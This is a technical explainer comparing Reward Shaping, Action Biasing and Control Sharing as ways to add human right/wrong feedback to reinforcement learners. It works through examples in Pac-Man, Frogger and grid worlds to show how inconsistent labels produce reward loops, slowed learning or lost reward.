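# Action Biasing, Control Sharing and Reward Shaping: three ways to add human feedback to reinforcement learning, and how they fail when the feedback is inconsistent

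## What do the task and the human each tell the learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. This can take thousands of attempts, and in some tasks a bad attempt costs money or injures somebody. A person who knows the task can shorten the process by watching the learner and marking its actions "right" or "wrong" as they happen. The person has to recognise good actions but doesn't need to know how to program.

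The learner can use the person's marks in three ways. Reward Shaping turns them into numbers and adds these to the task's reward. Action Biasing adds the numbers to the learner's scores for its possible actions, but only when it is choosing an action. Control Sharing sometimes skips the scores and takes the action with the most favourable marks. All three can speed up learning if the person is reliable, but marks from an unreliable person may not help, or may leave the learner worse off than with no marks at all.

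### Learning from reward alone

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested learners on a simplified Pac-Man with a five-by-five grid, two food pellets and one ghost. The learner gains 10 points for each pellet and another 500 for winning the game by eating both. It loses 1 point at each time step and 500 if the ghost catches it.

A *state* is one complete situation in this game: Pac-Man's square, the ghost's square and heading, and the pellets still uneaten. The *actions* are the four directions. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run. The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much future rewards count by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. Griffith and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a win ten steps away is worth about 452 points now. The states, actions, rules for moving from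 one state to the next, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Papers on this subject often write "MDP reward" for the task's own reward.

Many learners work by estimating *action values*. Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of the long-run discounted reward from taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the standard method, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule as

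Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the gap between what the learner now has reason to expect and what it expected before.

Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1. Pac-Man steps onto the last pellet and collects roughly 500 points, so the value of that move rises to 50. The preceding move gains nothing from the win until a later game, when Pac-Man takes the same route again and that move's value rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 50, or about 5 points. The effect of a win spreads back from the end of the game one move per visit, which is a large part of why unaided learning is slow.

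SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the value of the action the learner actually takes next, rather than the highest value among the available actions. This makes it "on-policy", meaning that it estimates the value of its current behaviour, including its mistakes. A SARSA learner that sometimes moves at random tends to stay farther from the ghost than a Q-learner does, because a random step beside the ghost can be fatal. Several experiments on human feedback use SARSA(λ), a version that also spreads each correction over recent moves.

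A learner needs some random moves because if it always took the action with the highest current estimate, it might never discover that another one is better. The simplest method, ε-greedy selection, takes the top-rated action most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), warn that a learner that explores too little may settle on a poor policy because it looks better than the unknown alternatives. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, so human feedback that permanently steers it away from an action removes that guarantee.

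Their remedy, Bayesian Q-learning, stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single number. It assumes that the total discounted reward after an action follows a bell curve with unknown mean and spread. For every action in every state, the learner keeps four numbers that define a probability distribution over both (a "normal-gamma" distribution), and it updates them with experience. To estimate the probability that an action is best, the program draws one random value from each action's distribution, notes which action has the highest value, and repeats. An action that has the highest value in 700 of 1,000 rounds has an estimated 70% chance of being the best. The estimate is rough because the method treats the values of different actions as independent, which they are not in a connected game. Griffith and colleagues, who used it as their unassisted learner, also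 had to add a hand-tuned parameter because it tends to explore too little.

### A poor signal without errors and a rich one with them

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses chess to illustrate the trouble with task reward. The reward is typically +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A brilliant opening move and a ruinous one both receive 0, and the learner gets no clue about either until the game ends. The signal is therefore sparse and delayed, but it is also flawless by definition, because the reward and the rules of the game together determine which policies are optimal. The learner's target is the reward as written, even if it misses part of what the designer wanted. Najar and Chetouani note how hard it is to anticipate every aspect of a complex task.

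Human feedback has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The trainer has some idea of where a move leads, so a single "wrong" can convey that the move will lose the game twenty steps later. The only delay is the time a person needs to judge the move and press a button. But people make mistakes, accept low standards and get bored. Knox and Stone later observed, in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), that human feedback is more like an action value than a task reward, since it already takes the future into account. That is a reason to doubt the practice of adding it to the reward.

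How far can a learner get on the human signal alone? Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built one to find out. They call it TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and it ignores the task reward entirely. It learns a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts what feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s. At each time step the program

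1. collects any feedback that has arrived since the previous step;
2. if there is some, compares it with the prediction for the action just taken and moves the prediction towards it;
3. takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the new state.

TAMER does not update its predictions when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped watching. It also does not add up future feedback, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered an action's later consequences. It did not need random exploration in these tests, because a good trainer keeps giving a bad action negative feedback until TAMER predicts better feedback for another action.

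In Tetris, with nine human trainers, TAMER learners cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Of the four rival methods that Knox and Stone list, one had reached 5 lines by then and the other three roughly none. Yet one of those three, a genetic algorithm, cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could get the program to play any better. The comparison is loose because the rivals' figures come from other groups' publications, but the differences are large enough to hold despite that.

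The second test was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained TAMER learners, which on average beat a well-tuned SARSA(λ) learner for the first five attempts and then performed about as well as it did. Learners with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than SARSA(λ). These results are clearer evidence that TAMER learns quickly at first than that its final performance is limited, though Knox and Stone's overall view is that TAMER learns sooner and many reward-driven learners later surpass it.

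That pattern suggested relying on the person early and on the reward later. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of doing so in 2010, including Reward Shaping, Action Biasing and Control Sharing. In all of them, only the task reward defines good behaviour, and Ĥ guides the learner towards it. By this standard, a trainer who prefers a different style of play is a source of error.

### How often the person speaks, and how often correctly

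Griffith and colleagues describe a trainer with two numbers. The *likelihood*, L, is the probability that an action receives a label at all, a label being one "right" or "wrong" mark on an action just taken. At L = 0.1 the person comments on one move in ten. The *consistency*, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. At C = 1 every label is correct. At C = 0.5 the labels are coin flips and carry no information. (Below 0.5 they become informative again, provided the learner knows to reverse them.)

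A trainer with C = 0.55 is much less likely to identify the best action than one with C = 0.8. Suppose a state has four actions, one of them best, and the person labels each action once. The labels single out the best action only if all four are correct. The chance of this is 0.8^4, or about 41%, at C = 0.8, and 0.55^4, or about 9%, at C = 0.55.

How quickly repetition helps depends strongly on C. If the person labels the same action nine times, the majority label is correct with probability 98% at C = 0.8 but only 62% at C = 0.55.

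This arithmetic assumes that errors are random and independent. Griffith and colleagues make the same assumption. In their model, the person knows the right answer, but noise flips some of the labels before they reach the learner. They could set C exactly because they simulated the person with a program that had a list of the best action in each state. Real trainers are inconsistent in other ways, which repetition does not average out.

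**Delay.** In Mountain Car a new action began about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in under 200 milliseconds. On that assumption, every label arrived after the learner had started another action. A correct label credited to the wrong action misleads the learner as much as an incorrect one. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for each signal over recent actions, which in Mountain Car were those between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Griffith and colleagues left the problem for future work.

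A trainer may expect more of the learner as training goes on. Heading vaguely towards the food may earn "right" at first, but the same action in the same state may earn "wrong" an hour later. For this reason, Knox and Stone treat the trainer's feedback as a moving target and would have the model give recent feedback more weight. They say that they had not tested the claim experimentally.

Animal trainers reward successively better approximations of the behaviour they want, a practice that gave "shaping" its name. A trainer who deliberately does the same with a program will mark a move "right" when it improves on the last attempt, even if it is not the best move. Such a label is inconsistent by the definition of C, although the trainer has made no mistake. Najar and Chetouani report that people who have only a feedback button also use it to hint at what the learner should do next. A program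 built to treat feedback as a judgment of the last move will misinterpret these hints.

So a single value of C describes a noisy button rather well and a human teacher only partly.

### Turning labels into numbers

In the versions that Griffith and colleagues tested, all three methods record feedback in the same way. A "right" label becomes a positive number, r_h, called the label size, and a "wrong" label becomes −r_h. A feedback table, H(s,a), stores the result for each action in each state. Knox and Stone use a learned model, Ĥ, instead of the table, so that feedback on one state also affects the learner in similar states that nobody has labelled.

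The size of a label has no natural unit, so Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept whichever worked best with perfect feedback. In Pac-Man, that was 100 for both Reward Shaping and Action Biasing, which makes one "right" label worth as much as ten food pellets.

The third quantity is the influence, B(s,a), which Knox and Stone (2012) write as β. It grows by a constant b whenever the person labels action a in state s, and shrinks by a constant d at all other time steps. The influence decays so that the task reward ultimately determines what the learner does. Griffith and colleagues used b = 1 and d = 0.001. If the decay is a plain subtraction, one label's influence lasts 1,000 steps.

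The methods differ in where they insert these numbers:

| Method | Where the feedback enters | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Shaping | The reward, before the learner updates Q | Learn from R(s,a) + B(s,a) · H(s,a) in place of R(s,a) |
| Action Biasing | The action scores, at the moment of choice | Take the action with the highest Q(s,a) + B(s,a) · H(s,a) |
| Control Sharing | The choice of who acts | With probability min(B(s,a), 1), take the action with the highest H(s,a); otherwise let the learner choose as usual |

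C appears nowhere in the table. A label from a trainer who is right 55% of the time raises B by exactly as much as a label from one who is never wrong. (Advise, the alternative that Griffith and colleagues propose, does weigh labels by an estimate of C.)

### Blocked learning and harm

Bad feedback can hurt learning to different degrees, measured against an unassisted learner that runs the same algorithm on the same task without feedback. Suppose the unassisted learner collects 10,000 points over 300 games. If the assisted learner collects 10,050, the feedback has barely helped, and the learning is *blocked*. If it collects 8,000, the feedback has done *harm*. Griffith and colleagues write that the three methods "blocked learning progress", but they seem to use "blocked" more loosely, to include results that fell below the baseline.

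Blocked learning counts against a method only when the labels contain usable information. At C = 0.5 they contain none, so the most we can expect of a method is to match the unassisted learner. Harm always counts against a method, because ignoring the human's feedback would have avoided it.

The result can also depend on when one measures performance. Knox and Stone measure both the total reward over a whole run and the performance at its end. A learner held back by bad advice for the first hundred games may earn less in total than one without advice, but perform just as well by the end. Griffith and colleagues report the total over 300 games, so harm in their figures means reward lost along the way, whether or not the learner eventually recovered.

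## How does Reward Shaping work, and how does it fail?

Under Reward Shaping, a "right" label works as a bonus and a "wrong" label as a fine. In place of the task's reward, R(s,a), the learning rule uses

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + B(s,a) · H(s,a)

The learner updates its action values and chooses its actions as before, so a programmer can add Reward Shaping to almost any existing learner. But the learner combines points from the task and points from the person in the same estimate, Q, and doesn't record which points came from which source.

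### One label on its way through the action values

In this example, the Pac-Man learner starts with every estimate at zero, a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a label size of 100. Pac-Man steps from square X to square Y, and the person presses "right". H for that step becomes 100 and B becomes 1, so the step earns −1 + 100 = 99 points instead of −1. The Q-learning rule then raises the estimate for that step from 0 to 9.9, a tenth of the way to 99.

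In the next game, Pac-Man steps from square W to square X. This step has no label and loses a point, but the best move from X is now valued at 9.9. The new estimate for the step is therefore 0.1 × (−1 + 0.99 × 9.9), or about 0.88. Without the earlier label, it would have been −0.1. On a later visit, the estimate for the step that leads to W rises a little too. The label's effect spreads backwards one move per visit, as the effect of a win does, but the learner doesn't have to win a game first.

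The person pressed the button once, but the program looks up H every time Pac-Man repeats the step. The second time, the bonus is again almost 100, and the estimate rises to about 18.8. The bonus keeps being added, slowly shrinking, until B reaches zero 1,000 steps later.

Bonuses also add up along a route. At the start of the route, the bonuses for five moves in a row labelled "right" are worth about 490 points, and those for ten are worth about 956. A person who approves of both a short route and a long one therefore makes the long one look better to the learner. The person's labels already take the future into account, and the learner counts it again when it adds up the bonuses.

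### Early systems that used the person as a source of reward

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that took part in LambdaMOO, an online community, and learned from its members' reactions. Over five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about twelve per person, and it learned non-trivial preferences for some of these users. Its rewards came from people, so it is a precedent for treating approval as reward, but not for adding approval to a separate task score. Griffith and colleagues credit Cobot's designers with a "drift" parameter that allows for people's tendency to give less feedback over time.

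Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal did combine the two signals, in a Q-learning agent that a person trained in a virtual kitchen. At each time step, the agent's reward was the sum of the person's reward and the task's. Knox and Stone point out that this agent added the person's reward directly to the current reward, whereas their own version adds the output of a learned model of the person. One button press in the kitchen therefore added to the reward only once, while under the rule above it adds to the reward every time the agent repeats the behavior.

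In a user study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*) found that people also used the reward button to hint at the next action. If somebody presses "right" to encourage the robot to pick up a bowl, Reward Shaping gives the bonus to whatever the robot did just before, and the update then spreads it to earlier moves. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance, and a second user study showed significant improvements on several measures. They later added an "undo" response to negative feedback, which made the agent return to its previous state after updating its values.

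### Which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer who adds points to a task's reward may change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any potentials, as long as they stay fixed. The same policies are then optimal with and without the bonus.

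Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper of the same name, gives a short proof. Let Q\* stand for the true optimal action values. They satisfy the Bellman equation, under which an action is worth its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states:

Q\*(s,a) = average of [ R(s,a) + γ · max Q\*(s′,a′) ]

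Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again:

Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = average of [ R(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max ( Q\*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, so the optimal action values in that task are Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank.

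The formula also removes any profit from going round in circles. Along a path from state s₀ to state sₙ, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the two cancel (a telescoping sum). Without discounting, a round trip earns zero, which *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) gives as the reason for using potentials. With discounting, a learner that circles forever collects −Φ(s₀) in total, because γⁿ shrinks to zero. A learner that finishes the game also collects −Φ(s₀), provided the final state has a potential of zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) notes that this condition is necessary in tasks that end. The bonuses add up to the same total whichever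 way the learner goes, so they can't favour one way over another.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a row of squares leading to a goal worth 100 points, where every step loses 1 point. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The learner then gains a point every time it steps forward and back, and with no discounting it can collect more this way than the goal is worth. If the designer instead gives the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gains 2 points but a step back loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

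Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who made this mistake when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that a bonus without the potential form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular game, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

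"Right" and "wrong" labels generally lack the potential form. Each state has a single potential, so the bonuses for different moves depend on one another. Without discounting, a bonus for moving from X to Y requires an equal penalty for moving back. With discounting, both moves can get a bonus, but the two bonuses together fix the potentials of X and Y, which help to set the bonus or penalty for every other move into or out of either state. A button press on one move doesn't constrain the others in this way, and the person may leave them unlabelled, label them wrongly, or give them more influence by labelling them more often. To supply a potential, the person would have to rate situations instead of moves, on a consistent scale, which somebody watching a game with two buttons cannot do. The ideal potential for a state is its true long-run value. In a grid world where each attempted move succeeded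 with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues approximated this value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which a programmer can easily calculate.

Even a perfect potential gives the learner only a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without bonuses that starts with the potentials added to its action values. Wrong potentials are therefore no worse than wrong initial action values, which a learner corrects with experience.

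### Two squares that pay more than the goal

Suppose two neighbouring squares, X and Y, each have a "right" label for moving to the other. The goal is worth 500 points and lies one step beyond X, so the label for moving from Y to X is correct and the one for moving from X to Y is a mistake. Each step costs 1 point, the label size is 100, the influence is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

A learner that moves back and forth between X and Y earns 100 − 1 = 99 points a step. If the influence stays at 1, the discounted total is 99 / (1 − 0.99) = 9,900. Reaching the goal earns 500 and ends the game, so moving back and forth forever is the optimal policy for the reward the learner now receives. A better learning algorithm would not prevent this, because it would find the same policy sooner.

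With a discount factor of 0.99, a potential Φ of −10,000 on both squares yields these two bonuses, because each move between them earns 0.99 × (−10,000) + 10,000 = 100. The goal has a potential of zero, so the same formula also gives a bonus of 10,000 for the step from X to the goal. Leaving is then worth 10,500 and shuttling 9,900. The difference of 600 is the same as without bonuses, when leaving is worth 500 and shuttling −100. The person's two labels supply the bonuses of 100 but not the bonus of 10,000 that would offset them.

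If the label size is 1, each bonus only cancels the cost of a step, so shuttling earns nothing and reaching the goal is worth far more. Shuttling is worth as much as the goal when the bonus reaches 6 points a step, because (6 − 1) / 0.01 = 500. This comparison assumes the learner has already found the goal. Before then, it may estimate the value of leaving at zero or less, in which case any loop that earns more than zero looks better.

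These calculations used an influence of 1, but each further label raises it. After a second "right" on each move, B is about 2 and the loop gives 199 points a step, so its value is 19,900. Even a label size of 1 does not stay safe as labels accumulate. Without decay, seven "right" labels on each move raise the bonus to 7 points a step, which gives the loop a value of 600.

This count assumes that H keeps only the latest label. Griffith and colleagues' rule doesn't specify whether new labels replace the old entry or add to it. If they add to it, B and H grow together and three labels per move are enough. If they replace it, a different problem arises because "wrong" labels also raise B. A move with nine "wrong" labels followed by one mistaken "right" has an influence of about 10, so with a label size of 100 it earns a bonus of 1,000.

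A loop can also arise without any mistaken label. Suppose the person correctly marks the move from Y to X as "right" but has not yet labelled the move from X to Y. The learner earns 99 on one step and loses 1 on the next, so the loop is worth about 4,925 points starting from Y. The bicycle failed in the same way, because it was rewarded for progress but not penalised for turning back. A person who keeps watching will eventually mark the move back as "wrong" and break the loop, but this may take a while if they comment on only one move in ten.

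### The loops in Frogger and Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues report that Reward Shaping could fall into such infinite loops when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent with the optimal policy. Their experiments used Pac-Man and a small version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The frog gains 500 points for crossing, loses 500 for hitting a car or falling into the water, and loses 1 for each time step. In Frogger the loops occurred whenever the label size was above 1, so they had to set it to 1.

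The two-square example roughly fits this observation. The loop is worth nothing with a label size of 1, but with 10, the next size tested, it is worth 900, more than the goal. The fit isn't exact because the state includes the cars' positions, so a frog that hops back and forth passes through many states, each with its own labels.

In the other game, where the label size stayed at 100, Pac-Man oscillated between adjacent cells until the ghost approached and drove it away. The incentive to oscillate remained, because at 99 points a step, six steps of oscillation earn more in bonuses than the 500 points Pac-Man loses when the ghost catches it.

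Griffith and colleagues call their Reward Shaping results misleading because of the loops, and they left the method out of their later test of different label sizes. In Frogger, the Reward Shaping scores come from a version so weak that one "right" label only offsets the penalty for one step.

### Can a program turn labels into a potential?

A method called dynamic potential-based advice tries to convert any kind of feedback, including unsafe labels, into a safe potential. The learner keeps a second table, Φ(s,a), alongside Q and trains it in the same way, but with the negative of the feedback as its reward. Once Φ has settled, the difference γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the original feedback. In the two-square loop, Φ would settle at −10,000, the figure worked out above.

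Here Φ depends on the action as well as the state, so subtracting it can change the ranking of actions. To recover the original best policy, the learner has to add back the current values of Φ, which change during training, when it chooses an action. The method originally called for adding back only the starting values, and nothing if these were zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is an error.

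They tested this on a two-by-two grid where the only task reward was 1 point for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gave 1 point for every move away from it. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even with extra random exploration, but the corrected method did. When they replaced the bad adviser with a good one, however, the corrected learner was slower than a learner with no advice. By the time the learner chose an action, Φ was usually more negative than when the bonuses were given, so adding it back took away more than the bonuses had added and discouraged the recommended moves.

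The correction thus restored the guarantee but removed the speedup that human feedback was meant to provide. Behboudian and colleagues also tested the corrected learner with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks it did worse than their own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, which does not change the task's reward. They conclude that the corrected method cannot turn good advice into faster learning, though another way of converting the advice might.

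### What remains after the influence fades

Knox and Stone rely on a simpler safeguard, which is to let the human's influence decay. Once B reaches zero, the original optimal policies are optimal again, and a learner that keeps trying every action will eventually recover the true action values. They make no other claim about the long run, and doubt that anyone could prove theoretical correctness without fragile assumptions about the person.

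The decay outpaces new feedback only if the person stops or nearly stops commenting. At the settings Griffith and colleagues used, the feedback's influence on an action grows over time if the action is labelled more often than about once in 1,000 steps. Their simulated person never tired of commenting, so the influence on common moves could keep growing throughout the run.

When B does fall to zero, the action values still contain the old bonuses. In the example of squares X and Y, suppose the bonuses stop only after both moves have reached their full value of 9,900. The learner takes the highest-rated move, steps from X to Y and loses a point. But the update rule compares the old estimate of 9,900 with −1 + 0.99 × 9,900, which is 9,800. The gap is 100, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls by only 10 points. The step back from Y to X lowers that move's estimate by a similar amount.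 Because each update relies on the other move's inflated estimate, both shrink by only about a tenth of a percent per update. A Q-learner that takes only its top-rated move would need more than 5,000 steps before it rated moving back and forth below the 500 points next door.

With a single label on each move and the usual decay, the damage is smaller. The bonus shrinks while the learner is still learning from it, and the two values peak at around 1,800. They still take roughly another 2,200 steps to fall below 500. Bayesian Q-learning, the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues used, may take longer, because its estimates become more certain with experience and new evidence changes them less. Throughout this time, the learner loses a point at every step, even though the task's reward is correct again.

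## How does Action Biasing work, and how does it fail?

Under Reward Shaping, the learner can go on losing points long after the bonuses have stopped, because its action values still contain them. Action Biasing keeps the person's marks out of those values. The learner uses the marks only when it chooses an action, and takes the one with the highest

Q(s,a) + B(s,a) · H(s,a)

It then updates Q from the task's reward alone, with the ordinary learning rule.

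Suppose again that Pac-Man steps from square X to square Y and the person presses "right". Pac-Man loses a point for the step, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the step's action value falls from 0 to −0.1, just as it would without the label. But H is now 100 and B is 1, so the next time Pac-Man stands on X, the learner scores this step at nearly 100 and takes it again. The label has no effect on the earlier step from W to X, whereas Reward Shaping would have passed some of the bonus back to it. The learner therefore has to reach X on its own before the label can help. But labels along a route also can't add up and make a long route look better than a short one.

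### When does a label outweigh experience?

Let g be a good action and b a bad one in the same state. The learner takes b if b's score is higher than g's, which after rearranging means

B(s,b)H(s,b) − B(s,g)H(s,g) > Q(s,g) − Q(s,b)

Both sides are in points. The left side is how strongly the labels favour b, and the right side is how strongly the learner's own experience favours g.

Suppose the learner values g at 80 and b at 20, the label size is 100, and the person has mistakenly labelled g "wrong" and b "right". With B at 1 for both actions, g scores 80 − 100 = −20 and b scores 20 + 100 = 120. As long as the two influences are equal, b wins until B falls to 0.3, because it needs 200B to be more than 60. This takes 700 steps if the program subtracts 0.001 from B at each step. If the only label is the mistaken "right" on b, then b needs 100B to be more than 60, and it wins for 400 steps.

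These are steps in the whole game, not visits to this one state. A learner that visits the state once every 50 steps would choose wrongly about 14 times in 700 steps and lose 60 points each time.

Many wrong choices lose fewer points than this, and the smaller the loss, the longer labels can outweigh experience. In the two-square example, the goal is worth 500 points and lies one step beyond X. Stepping back to Y first only delays reaching the goal by two steps, so a learner that already has the correct values rates that step at about 488. A mistaken "right" label on that step outweighs the 12-point difference until B falls below 0.12. A learner that never moves at random therefore shuttles between X and Y for about 880 steps. So Action Biasing can cause loops too, a danger that Griffith and colleagues mention in passing. But the loop ends once B falls below that threshold, because Q never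 contained a bonus that the learner must unlearn.

A large difference in value between two actions gives only limited protection against wrong labels. In this Pac-Man game, that difference is at most a little over 1,000 points, roughly the difference between a win and a loss. If both actions have the wrong label, an influence of just over 5 on each is enough to outweigh it. The learner would then walk into the ghost, however well it had learned not to. A smaller label size would reduce this danger, but it would also reduce the help from correct labels.

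### Two close relatives

Q augmentation, which Knox and Stone tested alongside Action Biasing, replaces Q with Q + βĤ throughout the learning rule as well as when choosing actions. If β stays fixed, the learner in effect starts with βĤ in its table instead of zeros, the same kind of head start that a potential gives under Reward Shaping.

Suppose action b is worth 20 and has a mistaken bonus of 100. Under Q augmentation, Q for b falls to −80, so the sum of Q and the bonus settles at the correct 20 without a fading schedule. Under Action Biasing, Q settles at 20 and the sum stays at 120 until the bonus's influence fades.

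Q augmentation's weakness is that it can also cancel correct advice. If the learner follows a good label many times before the reward for winning has spread back to that move, the bonus shrinks with nothing to replace it. In Knox and Stone's experiments, where the advice was useful, Q augmentation collected less reward than Action Biasing. They conclude that human feedback should guide the choice of actions without changing the update, but this depends on the advice being worth preserving.

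The other related method, which predates Action Biasing, comes from *Heuristically Accelerated Q–Learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2004). Its learner adds a "heuristic" to each action value when choosing an action and otherwise runs ordinary Q-learning. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the two methods use the same selection rule. The heuristic usually comes from a programmer's rule or from earlier learning, while Action Biasing gets its numbers from a person's reactions.

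In *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, Bianchi and colleagues also choose the size of the bias differently, giving the recommended action just enough to put it slightly ahead of the others. If three actions have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the rule recommends the first, it gets a bonus of 0.21 and the others get nothing. In Mountain Car, they used the rule "push in the direction the car is already moving". Within 500 attempts, the best solution found took 115 steps on average with this rule and 430 with plain Q-learning.

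This kind of bonus is never larger than it needs to be, but it grows whenever the learner's experience counts against the recommended action. At full weight, the learner takes the recommended action whenever it isn't choosing at random. With a fixed bonus of 100, the learner can at least choose another action if it values that action more than 100 points higher.

Bianchi and colleagues use the inequality above to limit the damage. If the heuristic lies between h_min and h_max, the learner will never choose an action that it rates more than h_max − h_min below the best one. For labels of ±100 with an influence of 1, the limit is 200 points. This limit covers only the learner's estimate of the loss from one choice, so the total loss over a game can be larger. In Griffith and colleagues' version, B has no stated maximum. Ten labels on each action can raise the limit to about 2,000 points, which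 is too high to have any effect in this game.

### What the 2013 description leaves open

Griffith and colleagues write only that H "stores the feedback signal". H could keep the latest label, which is perhaps the more natural reading, or a running sum of the labels. Knox and Stone's learned model, Ĥ, does something closer to averaging them. The choice matters much more when the labels disagree. The table below shows the bias, B · H, on one action when the last label is "wrong", the label size is 100, and decay is small enough to ignore.

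| Treatment of repeated labels | 8 "right", 2 "wrong" (B = 10) | 55 "right", 45 "wrong" (B = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| Add them up | +6,000 | +100,000 |
| Average them | +600 | +1,000 |

If H keeps only the latest label, it is wrong as often as the person is, which is 45% of the time at a consistency of 0.55. More labels make the bias larger but no more reliable, and each label that contradicts the previous one reverses its direction.

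If H is a running sum, a "right" followed by a "wrong" leaves no bias, so mistakes cancel out and repeated labels are more likely to favour the right action. But the surplus of "right" labels and the influence both grow, so their product grows roughly with the square of the number of labels. Random labels also produce a surplus. After 100 coin flips, one side is typically ahead by about 10, the surplus in the table's last column. A person who labels at random could therefore produce a bias of 100,000 points in a game where a win is worth 500.

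The description of the decay is ambiguous too. Griffith and colleagues write both that B is "decayed by a constant d" and that it is "reduced by d over time". The second wording suggests subtraction. If the program instead removes 0.1% of B at each step, the bad action in the earlier example wins for about 1,200 steps instead of 700. But for an action with many labels, proportional decay is faster. It reduces B from 10 to 0.3 in about 3,500 steps, while subtraction takes 9,700.

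Knox and Stone used proportional decay and also capped the influence. When a person trains the learner during the task, the program records how recently each kind of situation received training, using values between 0 and 1. It sets β by multiplying the values for the current situation by a constant, which for Action Biasing was 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in balancing a pole on a cart. β therefore can't exceed that constant, however much feedback the trainer gives. A trainer's mistake can also affect similar situations that they never saw.

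*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses yet another version of the rule, in which the person recommends an action for the coming move. That action gets +r_h and all the others get −r_h, so one mistaken recommendation has the same effect as both wrong labels in the earlier example. B starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt, no matter how often the person comments. Results for "Action Biasing" in different papers therefore come from different versions of the method.

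### What the learner doesn't find out

Although Q contains only task reward, the labels still affect what the learner knows because they affect which actions it tries. Najar and Chetouani say that when a method biases only the learner's decisions, the learner learns from the advice indirectly, by experiencing the effects of following it. If the advice is bad, the learner estimates a bad action more and more accurately but gets little information about the good one.

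The earlier example assumed that the learner already knew that g was worth 80. Suppose instead that it has never tried g and rates it at 0, but has learned that b is worth 20. It then still rates b higher after the influence has faded to nothing. If it moves at random 10% of the time and has four actions to choose from, it tries g on about one visit in 40. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs three tries to raise g's value above 20, which takes about 120 visits to that state. The harm can be greater if g is the only way into part of the game, because the learner also misses whatever it would have learned there.

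A mistaken "wrong" can be harder to correct than a mistaken "right", because the learner then avoids the action and the person rarely sees it again. After a mistaken "right", the learner keeps repeating the action, which gives the person more chances to label it. At L = 0.1 and C = 0.8, the action receives a correct "wrong" after 12.5 repetitions on average. A person who comments often can still repair a mistaken "wrong" by marking the alternatives "wrong" until the avoided action has the highest score again.

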